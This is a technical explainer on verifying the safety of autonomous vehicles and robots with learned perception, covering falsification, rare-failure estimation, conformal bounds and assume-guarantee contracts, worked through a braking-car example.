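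The unsafe set is approximated from sampled images and a learned value function, so there is no bound on its error. Chakraborty and colleagues used conformal prediction to set the monitor's threshold so that it should flag at least 99.5% of failure images, provided new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. The labels come from the approximate unsafe set, so this statistical guarantee covers agreement with that set and not the aircraft's true chance of leaving the runway. On one runway outside the calibration data, the monitor flagged 98.1% of failure images in clear weather. On another, it flagged 99.9%, but it raised so many false alarms that only about 70% of its decisions were correct.

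### Estimating how often a rare failure happens

A list of counterexamples doesn't include how likely each one is. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, estimate the probability of failure with importance sampling. They make perception errors more frequent in the simulator, then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

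P_fail ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ 1{run i fails} p(run i)/q(run i)

Here p is the probability of the run's perception outputs under the realistic error model, and q is their probability under the distorted one.

Suppose the braking car's detector independently misses the stalled vehicle in 20% of frames, and the car collides if it misses the vehicle in all seven frames. The probability of a collision is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. If engineers raise the miss rate to 90% in the simulator, about 48 of 100 runs end in a collision. Each collision is weighted by (0.2/0.9)⁷ ≈ 0.000027, so the estimated probability is 48 × 0.000027/100 ≈ 0.000013, which matches the true value. The engineers need only 100 runs for this estimate, instead of the many times 78,000 they would need at the original miss rate.

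The hard part in a realistic case is choosing q. Innes and Ramamoorthy learn it in stages, each time adjusting the distorted model towards the least safe runs of the previous batch. Their error model is a small network that takes a vehicle's type, position, rotation and degree of occlusion and predicts whether a detector will recognise it. They trained it on the detector's results for 37,498 labelled objects in real traffic photographs. The simulator therefore doesn't have to render realistic images, which avoids one large source of doubt.

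In one test, a car follows another at 70 km/h until the front car brakes suddenly. There were no crashes in 10,000 ordinary simulations. After ten learning stages of 100 runs each, 52 of 100 final runs ended in a crash, and the estimated crash probability was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Making the detector miss half of all frames caused crashes in 75% of runs but gave an estimate of about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Most of those misses happened where they made no difference, so the resulting crashes were extremely unlikely under the realistic model. The learned version kept the detection rate between 98% and 99.9% at safe distances and lowered it only as the cars came close.

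Innes and Ramamoorthy couldn't check the estimate, since ordinary simulation would take far too long. The estimate also shouldn't be read as a real car's crash rate, because the error model predicts misses only moderately well, leaves out weather and lighting, and treats frames as independent given the vehicle's position and type. If one vehicle in a million were unrecognisable to the detector in every frame, the true crash probability would be about one in a million, 200 million times the estimate.

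### When the search finds nothing

If engineers retrain the braking car's detector, search again and find no counterexample, the strength of that evidence depends first on how they searched. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) compares search tools on benchmark systems known to be faulty. On one of the harder benchmarks, one tool found a violation in all ten attempts and another in only one. An engineer using the second tool would usually have found nothing and could have concluded that the faulty system was safe.

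Random testing does support a bound, such as the earlier one of 1% from 300 successful trials. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) gives the general formula: if N independent episodes from the operating distribution all meet the requirement, then with confidence 1 − β the failure probability is at most

1 − β^(1/N)

If all 4,000 of Fremont and colleagues' runs had succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence would be 0.075%. This bound would apply to the simulated conditions they sampled, in which every time between 6 am and 6 pm was equally likely. The formula doesn't apply to a targeted search, where each test is chosen based on earlier results. Choosing tests this way is better for finding failures, but finding none has no simple statistical interpretation.

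A sampling bound can also be evidence that a system is unreliable. *SAVER* (2024) tested TaxiNet with noisy images from a starting point 5 m off the centre line and found that the aircraft had less than a 90% chance of getting within 1 m of the line. The test used 381 samples, enough to estimate the distribution of outcomes to within 10 percentage points at 99.9% confidence.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) goes further by computing a set that provably contains every state a camera-controlled system can reach. The method bounds how each pixel changes as the objects in the picture move and rotate. So far it has been applied to simple control tasks such as balancing a pole, whose images are far simpler than images of a road.

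| Method | What it produces | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional falsification | A list of counterexamples | The cases found |
| Reachability with sampled images | An approximate set of unsafe states | The sampled conditions, with no bound on the error |
| Adaptive sampling | An estimated failure probability | The error model and the simulator |
| Random runs with no failures | A statistical upper bound | The distribution the runs came from |
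| Guaranteed reachable sets | A proof | Every image the model of the scene allows |

Even the methods that give a bound cover only the conditions that engineers chose to vary, and the simulator must reproduce whatever causes the failures. Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane, their flight simulator, seemed to draw rain only when its intensity was set to about 25% or more. If they had included lighter rain, they would have tested the network on dry images and recorded the results as wet ones. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) verifies the taxiing task with a learned world model instead of a simulator, and separately evaluates that model's fidelity. Without such a check, a proof about the learned model would be weak evidence of how the aircraft behaves.

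Retraining made some conditions worse in both taxiing studies, so after each change engineers have to search the whole space again as well as replay the old counterexamples.

Repeating the loop also makes a passed test weaker evidence of safety. A car that fails in 1% of encounters has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 random trials without a failure. If engineers retrain and retest it 14 times without making it any safer, there is about an even chance that at least one version passes. To avoid this, they can choose the final version before testing it once on new trials, or require more trials after each failed attempt.

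## Combining module guarantees with contracts

Engineers can check each module against its own written condition and derive the system's safety from those conditions, which avoids some of the work of searching the whole system again after a module changes. The condition is usually a contract, a pair of statements (A, G), where A is what the module assumes about its inputs and surroundings and G is what it guarantees whenever A holds. Engineers who replace one module then need to recheck only that module's contract, provided the other modules' assumptions still hold.

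In *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026), a module satisfies its contract if A ⇒ G, meaning that in every run the assumption A is false or the guarantee G is true. A detector with the contract "in daylight, the distance error is at most 5 m" can therefore make distance errors of any size at night without breaking it.

### A contract for the braking car

So far, the braking car's planner has braked at the first report of the stalled vehicle. Suppose it now waits until the estimated distance is 58 m or less, so that it doesn't brake earlier than necessary. The car still needs 50 m to stop and still moves 2 m between frames.

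The dangerous errors are estimates that are too high. If an estimate can exceed the true distance by up to e metres, the planner may not brake until the true distance has fallen to 58 − e. The car can then travel up to 2 m more before the next frame, so it starts braking at 56 − e metres or earlier. This is at least 50 m only if e is at most 6 m. The planner's contract is therefore:

- **Assumption:** perception reports the vehicle in every frame with a distance error of at most 6 m, the car travels at no more than 20 m/s, and the brakes act within 0.5 s and deliver at least 5 m/s².
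- **Guarantee:** the car stops before it reaches the stalled vehicle.

| Error bound that perception guarantees | Latest point at which braking starts | Distance to spare | Meets the planner's assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 52 m | 2 m | Yes |
| 5 m | 51 m | 1 m | Yes |
| 6 m | 50 m | 0 m | Yes |
| 8 m | 48 m | −2 m | No |

The failed check means the contracts don't establish safety, but the car won't necessarily crash. A module that guarantees only an error of at most 8 m might never make an error above 6 m in practice. In the worst case the contracts allow, the car hits the stalled vehicle at about 4.5 m/s.

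With a 5 m bound, the car has 1 m to spare, which is less than it travels between frames. If perception misses the frame in which the planner should have started braking, the car starts braking at 49 m and can't stop in time. The guarantee must therefore cover missed detections as well as distance errors. It can also limit the module's reported uncertainty, as Deglurkar and colleagues' requirement does.

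### Refinement, composition and quotient

Engineers combine contracts with a few operations. In the formulas below, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

**Refinement** tells engineers when one contract can replace another. The contract (A, G) refines (A′, G′) if

A′ ⇒ A and (G ∨ ¬A) ⇒ (G′ ∨ ¬A′)

To refine an old contract, a new one must apply wherever the old one did and guarantee at least as much there. For example, "an error of at most 5 m in any light" refines "an error of at most 6 m in daylight". "At most 5 m in daylight" has a tighter error bound than "at most 6 m in any light" but doesn't refine it, because it applies only in daylight.

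**Composition** gives the contract for two connected modules:

- Assumption: (A ∧ A′) ∨ (A ∧ ¬G) ∨ (A′ ∧ ¬G′)
- Guarantee: (G ∨ ¬A) ∧ (G′ ∨ ¬A′)

The combined contract guarantees that both modules satisfy their own contracts. The last two terms of its assumption describe runs in which a module breaks its contract, which can't happen if both modules satisfy theirs. Including these runs lets engineers drop any assumption about one module that the other already guarantees. For example, perception's 5 m bound satisfies the planner's 6 m assumption. The car's combined contract then assumes only conditions that neither module guarantees, such as a clear view, a speed of at most 20 m/s and working brakes.

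**Quotient** works backwards from a target (A, G) for the system and a contract (A′, G′) for the part that already exists. It gives the least demanding contract for the missing part:

- Assumption: A ∧ (G′ ∨ ¬A′)
- Guarantee: (A′ ∧ G) ∨ ¬A ∨ (A′ ∧ ¬G′)

A new module and the existing part together meet the target exactly when the new module's contract refines the quotient. For the braking car, the quotient requires perception to report the vehicle in every frame with an error of at most 6 m. A module that reports it in every frame and guarantees an error of at most 5 m therefore qualifies, while one that guarantees only 8 m does not.

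The quotient depends on how engineers write the planner's contract. The current contract limits errors in both directions, although an estimate that is too low only makes the car brake early. If the contract instead specified exactly when the planner starts braking and that it then keeps braking, the quotient would require only one estimate of 58 m or less before the car passes the 50 m point. This requirement is similar to the weakest assumption that Păsăreanu and colleagues compute.

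Pacti, an open-source tool, computes these operations automatically. The difficult part is removing internal variables, such as the estimated distance. Both modules' contracts mention it, but it passes only from perception to the planner, so it shouldn't appear in the contract for the whole car. Pacti replaces an assumption that mentions the estimate with a condition that is sufficient whatever value the estimate takes. In a guarantee, it keeps only what still follows about the other variables. Pacti originally handled true-or-false statements and linear inequalities, and Narter and colleagues extended it to requirements over time, such as "always keep a clearance". Its answers can be more cautious than necessary. On non-trivial random problems, the extension found the exact answer 35.3% of the time for assumptions and 78.6% for guarantees. Computing time also rises steeply with the number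 of variables to remove. For assumptions in one family of true-or-false problems, it rose from 0.06 s for two variables to 27 s for six and more than ten minutes for eight.

Narter and colleagues tried the extension on an emergency braking system. A supervisor chooses a speed from the measured distance to an obstacle, and the vehicle follows that speed to within 0.5 m/s. Composing the two contracts revealed a mismatch. When the obstacle is between 15 and 20 m away, the supervisor can command a speed below 2 m/s, but the vehicle's contract assumes that any command to keep moving is for at least 2 m/s. The combined contract therefore assumes that the obstacle is never in that range. A car approaching an obstacle normally passes through that range, so engineers would have to change one of the modules.

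They also used the quotient to derive requirements for the supervisor. For example, its speed command in m/s must not exceed the distance in metres minus 1.5. Computing the composition and the quotient together took a median of 0.93 s. This check is useful because engineers could easily overlook such a mismatch when reviewing each specification separately. But the contracts assume that the measured distance is correct, and the algebra can't establish whether a learned perception module meets its guarantee.

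### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois developed perception contracts to connect a learned module's errors with the safety of the whole system. A perception contract M gives, for each true state x, the set M(x) of estimates that the module may return. With a 5 m error bound and the stalled vehicle 62 m away, M(x) contains every estimate from 57 to 67 m. The contract must meet two conditions:

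1. **Conformance:** in every environment under consideration and every state in a set R, the real module's estimate lies in M(x).
2. **Correctness:** from every state in R, whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives, the next state is also in R.

R is a set of safe states within which a suitable controller can always keep the system. Permitting a larger set of estimates makes conformance easier to satisfy but correctness harder. For the braking car, the error bound must be at least perception's largest actual error and at most 6 m.

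Engineers build the contract from data. They drive in varied conditions, record pairs of true states and estimates, and fit a function that returns a set of estimates for each state. Earlier work used piecewise linear functions and decision trees, and applied the contracts to lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight. Engineers can prove correctness by analysing the controller and the vehicle's motion. Conformance is harder to prove because it depends on a neural network and every image the camera might capture, so they usually check it only on recorded data.

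The car can't use M directly while driving, because it doesn't know the true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, which appeared in September 2026, therefore reverses the contract:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

This is the set of true states that could have produced estimate y. If the estimate is 60 m and the bound is 5 m, the stalled vehicle could be anywhere from 55 to 65 m away, and the corrected system acts as if it were at 55 m. The safety proof requires any command that is safe in a riskier state to be safe in a less risky one too. For example, braking for a vehicle at 55 m is also safe if the vehicle is at 65 m. But if another car is close behind, braking hard is also risky, and there may be no single ordering of states from safest to riskiest.

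The paper trains a Bayesian neural network to learn the reversed contract directly, using about 5,000 pairs from three hours of driving in CARLA. The network gives a spread of answers when queried repeatedly. In the tests, the car had to stay in its lane and keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Three roads, six weather conditions and three steering controllers made 54 scenarios. The car completed all 54 safely with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather with the real detectors. With the correction, it completed those nine and 33 of the other 45 (73%) safely. The corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception.

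The paper's results for each steering controller differ sharply:

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Rescued by correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simple kinematic controller | 15 | 15 |

The paper attributes the 12 remaining failures to true states that fell outside the predicted set. The detectors and the correction were the same in every row, so the controller also made a difference, perhaps because it affects which states the car enters.

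On new scenarios, the predicted set contained the true state in 91.2% of samples, but the safety theorem requires 100%. If the misses were independent, only about one 100-step run in 10,000 would have none. They probably cluster, but many of the rescued runs may still have included some. The 73% is therefore evidence that the correction helps in practice, but the theorem doesn't fully explain that result. The detectors date from 2018 and 2023, so newer ones might leave fewer failures to correct.

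### Guarantees that hold with a probability

When engineers can't prove that a network stays within an error bound, they can limit how often it exceeds the bound. Conformal prediction does this with a calibration sample. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, describe the basic method:

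1. Measure the error in N calibration encounters.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Use the error in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound.

The error in a new encounter then stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − α. With 999 calibration encounters and α = 1%, the bound is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 5 m, perception satisfies the planner's assumption of at most 6 m of error in at least 99% of encounters.

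This works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The method therefore needs no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution, but it does require the encounters to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Successive frames usually aren't exchangeable, because their errors are related and the error distribution can change as the car moves.

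The 99% is an average over all encounters, so the failures may still be concentrated in the most dangerous ones. A very small α also requires a very large sample. If α is one in a million, engineers need at least 999,999 calibration encounters to get a finite bound.

A contract has to hold for a whole drive, and engineers can extend a per-frame guarantee with the union bound. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Suppose the chance of violating the error bound is one in a million per frame. At ten frames a second, an hour contains 36,000 frames, so

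P(at least one violation in an hour) ≤ 36,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 3.6%

The union bound of 3.6% holds however the violations are related. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 3.5%. If they always came in runs of 100 frames, it would be only about 0.036%. The bound is not an estimate of the crash rate, because most violations would happen when there was no stalled vehicle to hit.

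Lowering the hourly limit to one in a million this way would require a chance per frame of at most one in 36 billion, and conformal prediction would need about 36 billion calibration samples for that. Geng and colleagues note that even with less extreme targets, the error bounds become too conservative to be practical as the number of time steps grows.

### Error bounds that depend on the state

Engineers can avoid adding up frames by treating a whole run as one sample and recording its largest error. But the bound then applies to the entire run, even if all the large errors happen in one kind of situation. Geng and colleagues observe that perception errors often depend on the system's state. For example, camera images may blur at high speed, and lidar beams may reflect badly at certain angles. They divide the possible states into regions and give each region its own bound:

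1. For each calibration run, record the largest error in each region.
2. Apply conformal prediction to these values to get an error bound for region i, with a violation chance of αᵢ over a whole run.
3. Keep the sum of all the αᵢ at or below the total allowed chance α.

The union bound now sums over a handful of regions instead of thousands of frames. Geng and colleagues choose the boundaries with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. The search favours small error bounds in regions the system visits often or early in a run, because uncertainty from early errors grows over time.

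Reachability analysis then computes every state the system can reach if each error stays within its region's bound. A real run stays inside the computed sets with probability at least 1 − α, so if these sets contain no unsafe states, the system is safe for the length of the run with at least that probability.

Suppose the braking car's distance errors can reach 8 m while the stalled vehicle is more than 56 m away, but only 5 m once it is closer. A single bound of 8 m would not satisfy the planner's contract. However, an 8 m error beyond 56 m does no harm, because the car doesn't need to brake yet. Within 56 m, the 5 m bound ensures that the car starts braking at least 51 m from the stalled vehicle. The regional bounds are therefore enough to show that the car stops with at least 1 m to spare.

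Geng and colleagues tested the method on a tenth-scale racing car with lidar and on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In Mountain Car, the car's position was estimated from images. For both systems, they report significantly smaller reachable sets than with error bounds that vary with time instead of state.

The amount of computation depends heavily on branching. When a reachable set overlaps two regions, the software has to follow each possibility separately, and the branches can multiply at every step. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches, which makes the sets somewhat larger but allows some calculations to finish that otherwise wouldn't.

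The guarantee requires an accurate model of the vehicle's motion. It also applies only to the controller that produced the calibration runs, since a different controller would take the vehicle through different states. Guaranteeing a small chance of violation takes a lot of data. With seven regions and a total α of 5% divided equally, each region needs at least 139 runs. With a total α of one in a million, each needs about 7 million.

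### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

In most stacks, engineers can prove contracts for some modules but only test others. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs and test results. It gives each contract a lower bound p on the probability that the contract holds, and a confidence c in that bound. A proof checked by Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, gives p = 1. Random simulations give a statistical bound. Users can also enter an assumption, such as a sensor manufacturer's specification.

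ScenicProver uses Pacti to compute many of the combined contracts, and users supply Lean proofs where Pacti can't confirm a refinement. When it composes two contracts, the probability that both hold is at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1, with confidence c₁c₂

By the union bound, the probability that at least one contract fails is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities. If perception satisfies its contract with probability 99.9% and the brakes satisfy theirs with probability 99.5%, both contracts hold with probability at least 99.4%. Engineers can multiply the confidences only if they gather the two pieces of evidence independently.

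One case study is an emergency braking system with a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. The radar's accuracy guarantee applies if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's applies if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. Perception uses the median of the three distances, so if the radar and laser are both accurate, the result is accurate whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues could therefore prove perception's accuracy for 35% of the scenes and use all their simulation time on the other 65%. They also proved that the controller commands full braking when the car ahead is too close, and assumed that the brakes then deliver the required slowdown at least 99% of the time.

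The other case study is a simulated drone that flies along a wall in wind. It must keep a minimum distance from the wall and the floor, and move closer when it is too far away. Proofs and sensor specifications covered 53% of the scenes.

| System | Bound after 8 hours, testing all scenes | Bound after 8 hours, using proofs and specifications | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
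| Drone | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

The drone's improvement is about the size expected from the saved simulation time. Simulating only 47% of the scenes lets the same time budget cover about 2.1 times as many scenes, and the largest failure rate consistent with the tests fell by a similar factor, from 0.39% to 0.19%.

The saving for the braking system is only a factor of about 1.5, which is too small to explain why Vin and colleagues report a better bound after 15 minutes than whole-system testing gave after eight hours. A likely explanation is that the simulated sensors sometimes failed in conditions where the manufacturers guarantee they won't. Whole-system testing would count those failures, but the contract argument excludes them. If so, the better bound depends on the manufacturers' specifications being accurate.

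The proofs also take work to write. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing those for the braking system by hand, but the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the drone's in a few minutes. Lean checks the proofs in either case, so using an AI tool doesn't weaken the guarantee.

These bounds are still far from one failure in a million. The drone's 99.61% bound corresponds to about 1,800 test runs in eight hours, assuming none of them failed. At that speed, reaching a bound of one in a million would take about 1.7 years of simulation even with the proofs, although engineers could run many simulators at once. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

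### Checking the model in a new environment

A probabilistic guarantee about perception may stop being true when the car moves to a new city. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, calculate a separate probability that the model behind the guarantee still fits:

1. **Abstraction:** divide the states into small tiles, and record how often perception returns each estimate in each tile. Put a confidence interval around each frequency, then combine these intervals with the known controller and motion model. The result resembles Badithela and colleagues' Markov chain, but with ranges in place of single probabilities.
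2. **Verification:** use a model checker, a program that analyses such models automatically, to find the lowest probability of meeting the requirement that the ranges allow.
3. **Validation:** collect data in the new environment and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that its true frequencies lie within the ranges.

The result contains two probabilities, for example "there is a 70% chance that the model fits this city, and if it does, the car meets its requirement at least 99% of the time". Wider ranges raise the first probability but lower the second, so engineers have to trade them off.

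One test used a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. The model had 576 tiles, with 200 estimates for each, and took about two minutes to build on a laptop. The guaranteed probability of success was between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on the starting point. In four sets of 1,000 runs, the vehicle succeeded every time, so the guaranteed probability was well below the observed success rate.

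The guaranteed probability also depended strongly on tile size. Reducing the tile width from 0.8 to 0.75 units raised it from 0.067 to 0.695. For a width of 0.5, the paper gives 0.9998 in this comparison but 0.69 to 0.84 in its main results, and doesn't explain the difference.

Peper and colleagues also applied the method to Mountain Car, using a model with 1,008 tiles that took about five minutes to build. They report a guaranteed probability of 0.9991 of reaching the goal from two starting states, but in both the car is already near the top and moving fast. These results don't cover the harder part of the task, which is building up enough momentum.

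For the first system, the validation step clearly separated familiar environments from changed ones. The probability that the model fitted was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four datasets from the original environment and zero for ten datasets with shifted estimates. But these shifts were large enough to cut the success rate to about 50% or less. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they couldn't conclusively label them as familiar or changed. A shift that raised the braking car's collision rate from one in a million to one in a thousand could be much harder to detect.

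The reported probability is also the median over all tiles, while the theorem covers the lowest value for any tile. Peper and colleagues prefer the median because tiles with little data can make the lowest value misleadingly small. But the median can stay high even if the model fits badly in almost half the tiles. For the braking car, the distances between 62 and 50 m would make up only a small share of the tiles, so the median would hardly change even if perception got much worse there.

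## Why module guarantees often fail to add up

A contract argument can show that a set of module guarantees makes the whole car safe, but only if several premises about the modules and the road are true:

1. Engineers can check the assumptions in each contract.
2. The data behind each module's guarantee match the conditions it will meet in the finished stack.
3. The modules' errors are independent, or engineers know how strongly they depend on each other.
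4. The contracts don't support each other in a circle.
5. The car can still drive after every module has allowed for its worst case.
6. The modules exchange quantities that a contract can describe.

A false premise usually means the car can crash even though every module passed its own check. The exception is the premise about worst cases. If that is false, the car may be safe but hardly able to move.

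### Assumptions that nobody has tested

A proof is about a model of the car and about data collected before the car drives. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the step from the model to the road as

(guarantee holds for the model) ∧ (assumptions hold) ⇒ (guarantee holds for the real system)

They count a statement as an assumption only if some observation could contradict it, which rules out "The environment behaves reasonably."

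Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published between 2014 and 2024, and labelled each assumption by subject. Modelling accounted for 53.8% of the labels, and sensing and perception together for only 8.5%. Safety was the most common guarantee, yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions for safety guarantees than for feasibility or performance guarantees. Li and colleagues conclude that many papers leave the link between perception and safety implicit. The true share of perception assumptions may be somewhat higher, because some may have been labelled under the broad category of abstractions and the search probably found too few perception papers.

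The number of assumptions also matters, and the papers average about four each. If a stack had five modules with four assumptions each, and each assumption held in 99.9% of encounters, the union bound would guarantee only that all 20 hold together in at least 98% of encounters.

The best response is to write assumptions as conditions engineers can measure. One paper in the survey assumes that a sensor loses at most k of any m consecutive measurements. For the braking car, the matching assumption is that perception misses the vehicle in at most six of any seven consecutive frames, so that the planner gets a report by the 50 m point. Engineers can test this on labelled recordings, but the car can't test it while driving without a second sensor, because a missed vehicle produces the same object list as an empty road.

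Li and colleagues also recommend reporting how the guarantee changes when an assumption is relaxed, which helps engineers decide what to check first. Each extra metre of distance error reduces the braking car's margin by 1 m, but a drop in braking from 5 to 4 m/s² reduces it by 10 m.

### Data from the old stack

A statistical bound on a module's errors assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Changing another module can break this assumption. Suppose a detector exceeds its error bound in 0.1% of encounters at 15 m/s and 2% of encounters at 20 m/s. If the planner drives at 20 m/s in 5% of encounters and at 15 m/s in the rest, the overall rate is about 0.2%. A new planner that drives at 20 m/s in half of encounters raises the rate to about 1%, even though the detector is unchanged.

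A worst-case contract avoids the problem, because a bound that holds in every state doesn't depend on how often the car visits each one. Such a bound is hard to prove for a neural network, but sometimes possible to prove for a simpler detector. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a lidar detector based on geometry instead of learning. The detector is guaranteed to find any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This guarantee still holds if the planner changes, but it covers only whether an obstacle exists, not whether it is a pedestrian or a parked van.

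The other reply is to recalibrate after every redesign. The new bound may then lead engineers to change the planner again, which changes the data again. Suppose the distance error of the braking car's perception module is at most 5 m at 19 m/s and rises by 1 m for each extra 1 m/s. The planner still begins braking once the estimated distance is 58 m or less. Engineers calibrate at 19 m/s and then let the car drive as fast as the 5 m bound allows:

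0.5v + v²/10 ≤ 58 − 5 − 0.1v

At the new top speed of 20.2 m/s, the error can reach 6.2 m, and the car could need 1.2 m more room than it has. Recalibrating at that speed sets the error bound to 6.2 m, which lowers the top speed to just under 20 m/s. The error at this lower speed is slightly less than 6 m, which is within the bound, so the contract holds and the engineers can stop recalibrating.

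The process settles because each correction is smaller than the one before. If the error bound rose by more than about 4.6 m for each extra 1 m/s, the corrections would grow instead.

Performative prediction is a related problem in which a model's output changes the data it is later trained on. Repeated retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with one lowest point) and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. These results don't carry over directly to a driving stack, because neural network losses generally aren't convex and a redesigned planner can change its behaviour abruptly.

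Engineers can do without convergence if they have one finished version whose assumptions hold on data collected with that version. Producing one is difficult because every new version needs its own calibration sample.

### Errors with a common cause

In the earlier fault tree, a camera and a radar that each missed the stalled vehicle in one encounter in 1,000 together met a limit of one in a million. Multiplying the two rates this way is valid only if the misses are independent. In general,

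P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(radar misses, given that the camera misses)

If heavy rain affects both sensors and the radar misses 10% of the vehicles that the camera misses, both miss a vehicle in one encounter in 10,000, which is a hundred times the intended rate.

"Independent" can also describe how modules are connected, which is a weaker condition. Bansal and colleagues call two functions independent if neither one's output feeds into the other, directly or through other modules. By this definition, lane detection and obstacle detection are independent even when they use the same sensor data. A fault in one can't pass to the other, but low sun could still cause a fault in both.

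Learned safety checks raise the same concern. Some robots use foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then applied to many tasks. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that a check on such a model shouldn't share its parameters or training objectives, and should share as little training data as possible. The paper acknowledges that this is hard to ensure when the check is itself a foundation model, because models from different developers can have overlapping training data and similar designs.

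Engineers can measure how much the radar's misses depend on the camera's. To show with 95% confidence that the radar misses at most one in 1,000 of the vehicles that the camera misses, they need about 3,000 camera misses, and the radar must detect the vehicle every time. On ordinary roads this would take about 3 million encounters, as many as testing the pair directly. They save effort only if they can cause camera misses on purpose, for example by driving a test track in low sun, and the result then covers only the causes they thought to test.

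### When contracts depend on each other

Suppose the perception module's contract guarantees a distance error of at most 5 m as long as the car brakes no harder than 6 m/s², because harder braking tilts the camera. The planner's contract limits braking to 5 m/s² as long as the distance error is at most 6 m. Each contract guarantees what the other assumes, so together they seem to prove that the error stays within 5 m and braking within 5 m/s².

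Together, the two contracts don't prove that braking and distance error stay within their limits. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² while the distance error is 15 m, both contracts still hold, because both of their assumptions are false. In such a run, the large error and the hard braking cause each other.

The argument becomes sound if each guarantee relies only on what has already happened. Let Mₜ mean that the car has braked no harder than 6 m/s² up to frame t, and let Eₜ mean that the distance error in frame t is at most 6 m. The proof then uses induction over time:

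1. **Start:** M₀ is true.
2. **Perception:** if Mₜ is true, then Eₜ is true.
3. **Planning:** if E₀ to Eₜ are all true, the car brakes no harder than 5 m/s² until the next frame, so Mₜ₊₁ is true.

M₀ implies E₀, which implies M₁, which implies E₁, and so on for the whole drive. The argument is not circular, because the planner can't affect a frame that the camera has already taken.

Li and colleagues found that many safety guarantees hold only if the system starts in one of a declared set of initial states, a condition that is easy to overlook. If a driver switches the system on during an emergency stop, the starting condition M₀ is false and the induction has no base case.

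Each step must also hold without exception. If perception meets its contract in 99.9999% of frames, the union bound limits the chance that the combined guarantee fails during a drive, but neither contract covers how the car recovers afterwards. Engineers need another guarantee for that, such as one that the planner will limit braking to less than 6 m/s² after any single bad frame.

Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, apply this kind of reasoning to a whole journey. They divide driving into three types of situation: following a road, merging, and crossing a junction. They argue that an autopilot that is safe in each type is safe throughout the journey if simple conditions hold at every transition between types. In earlier work, they showed that the contracts of several centrally coordinated vehicles form an inductive invariant, a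 condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. But they assume that a separate module has already solved perception, so their results don't resolve the circular dependency between perception and planning.

This circular dependence between modules is stronger in newer stacks. In *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) describe perception modules that use an analysis of the traffic situation to decide where to look, and planning and prediction modules that pass information to each other. They warn that checking each module separately is not enough for such systems, because the whole loop can behave badly even when every value passed between modules is permissible.

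Induction over frames doesn't help directly if prediction and planning depend on each other within the same frame. Engineers can break this circular dependency by basing each forecast on the plan from the previous frame. That plan would be 0.1 s old, which is probably acceptable in steady traffic but less so during a sudden manoeuvre.

### Accumulated conservatism

Each module's contract allows for that module's worst case, and these allowances add up. The table shows the highest speed at which the braking car is guaranteed to stop for the stalled vehicle. The planner brakes at the first report, and each row includes the allowances from the rows above it.

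| Added worst case | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| None (braking at 5 m/s², no missed frames, 62 m view) | 22.5 m/s |
| The brakes deliver only 4 m/s² | 20.4 m/s |
| Perception misses six frames | 18.3 m/s |
| The car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time | 17.5 m/s |
| The view shrinks from 62 m to 50 m | 15.2 m/s |

The car must slow from 81 to 55 km/h, although each allowance is reasonable alone. If each of the four conditions occurred independently in 1% of encounters, all four would coincide in one encounter in 100 million. Engineers could let the car drive faster by measuring its total stopping distance in many encounters and setting a single statistical bound on that total, instead of adding four worst cases.

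But the conditions may not be independent. Heavy rain can weaken braking, hide vehicles and shorten the view at the same time, and then the slow speed is justified. The amount of unnecessary caution therefore depends on how the errors are related.

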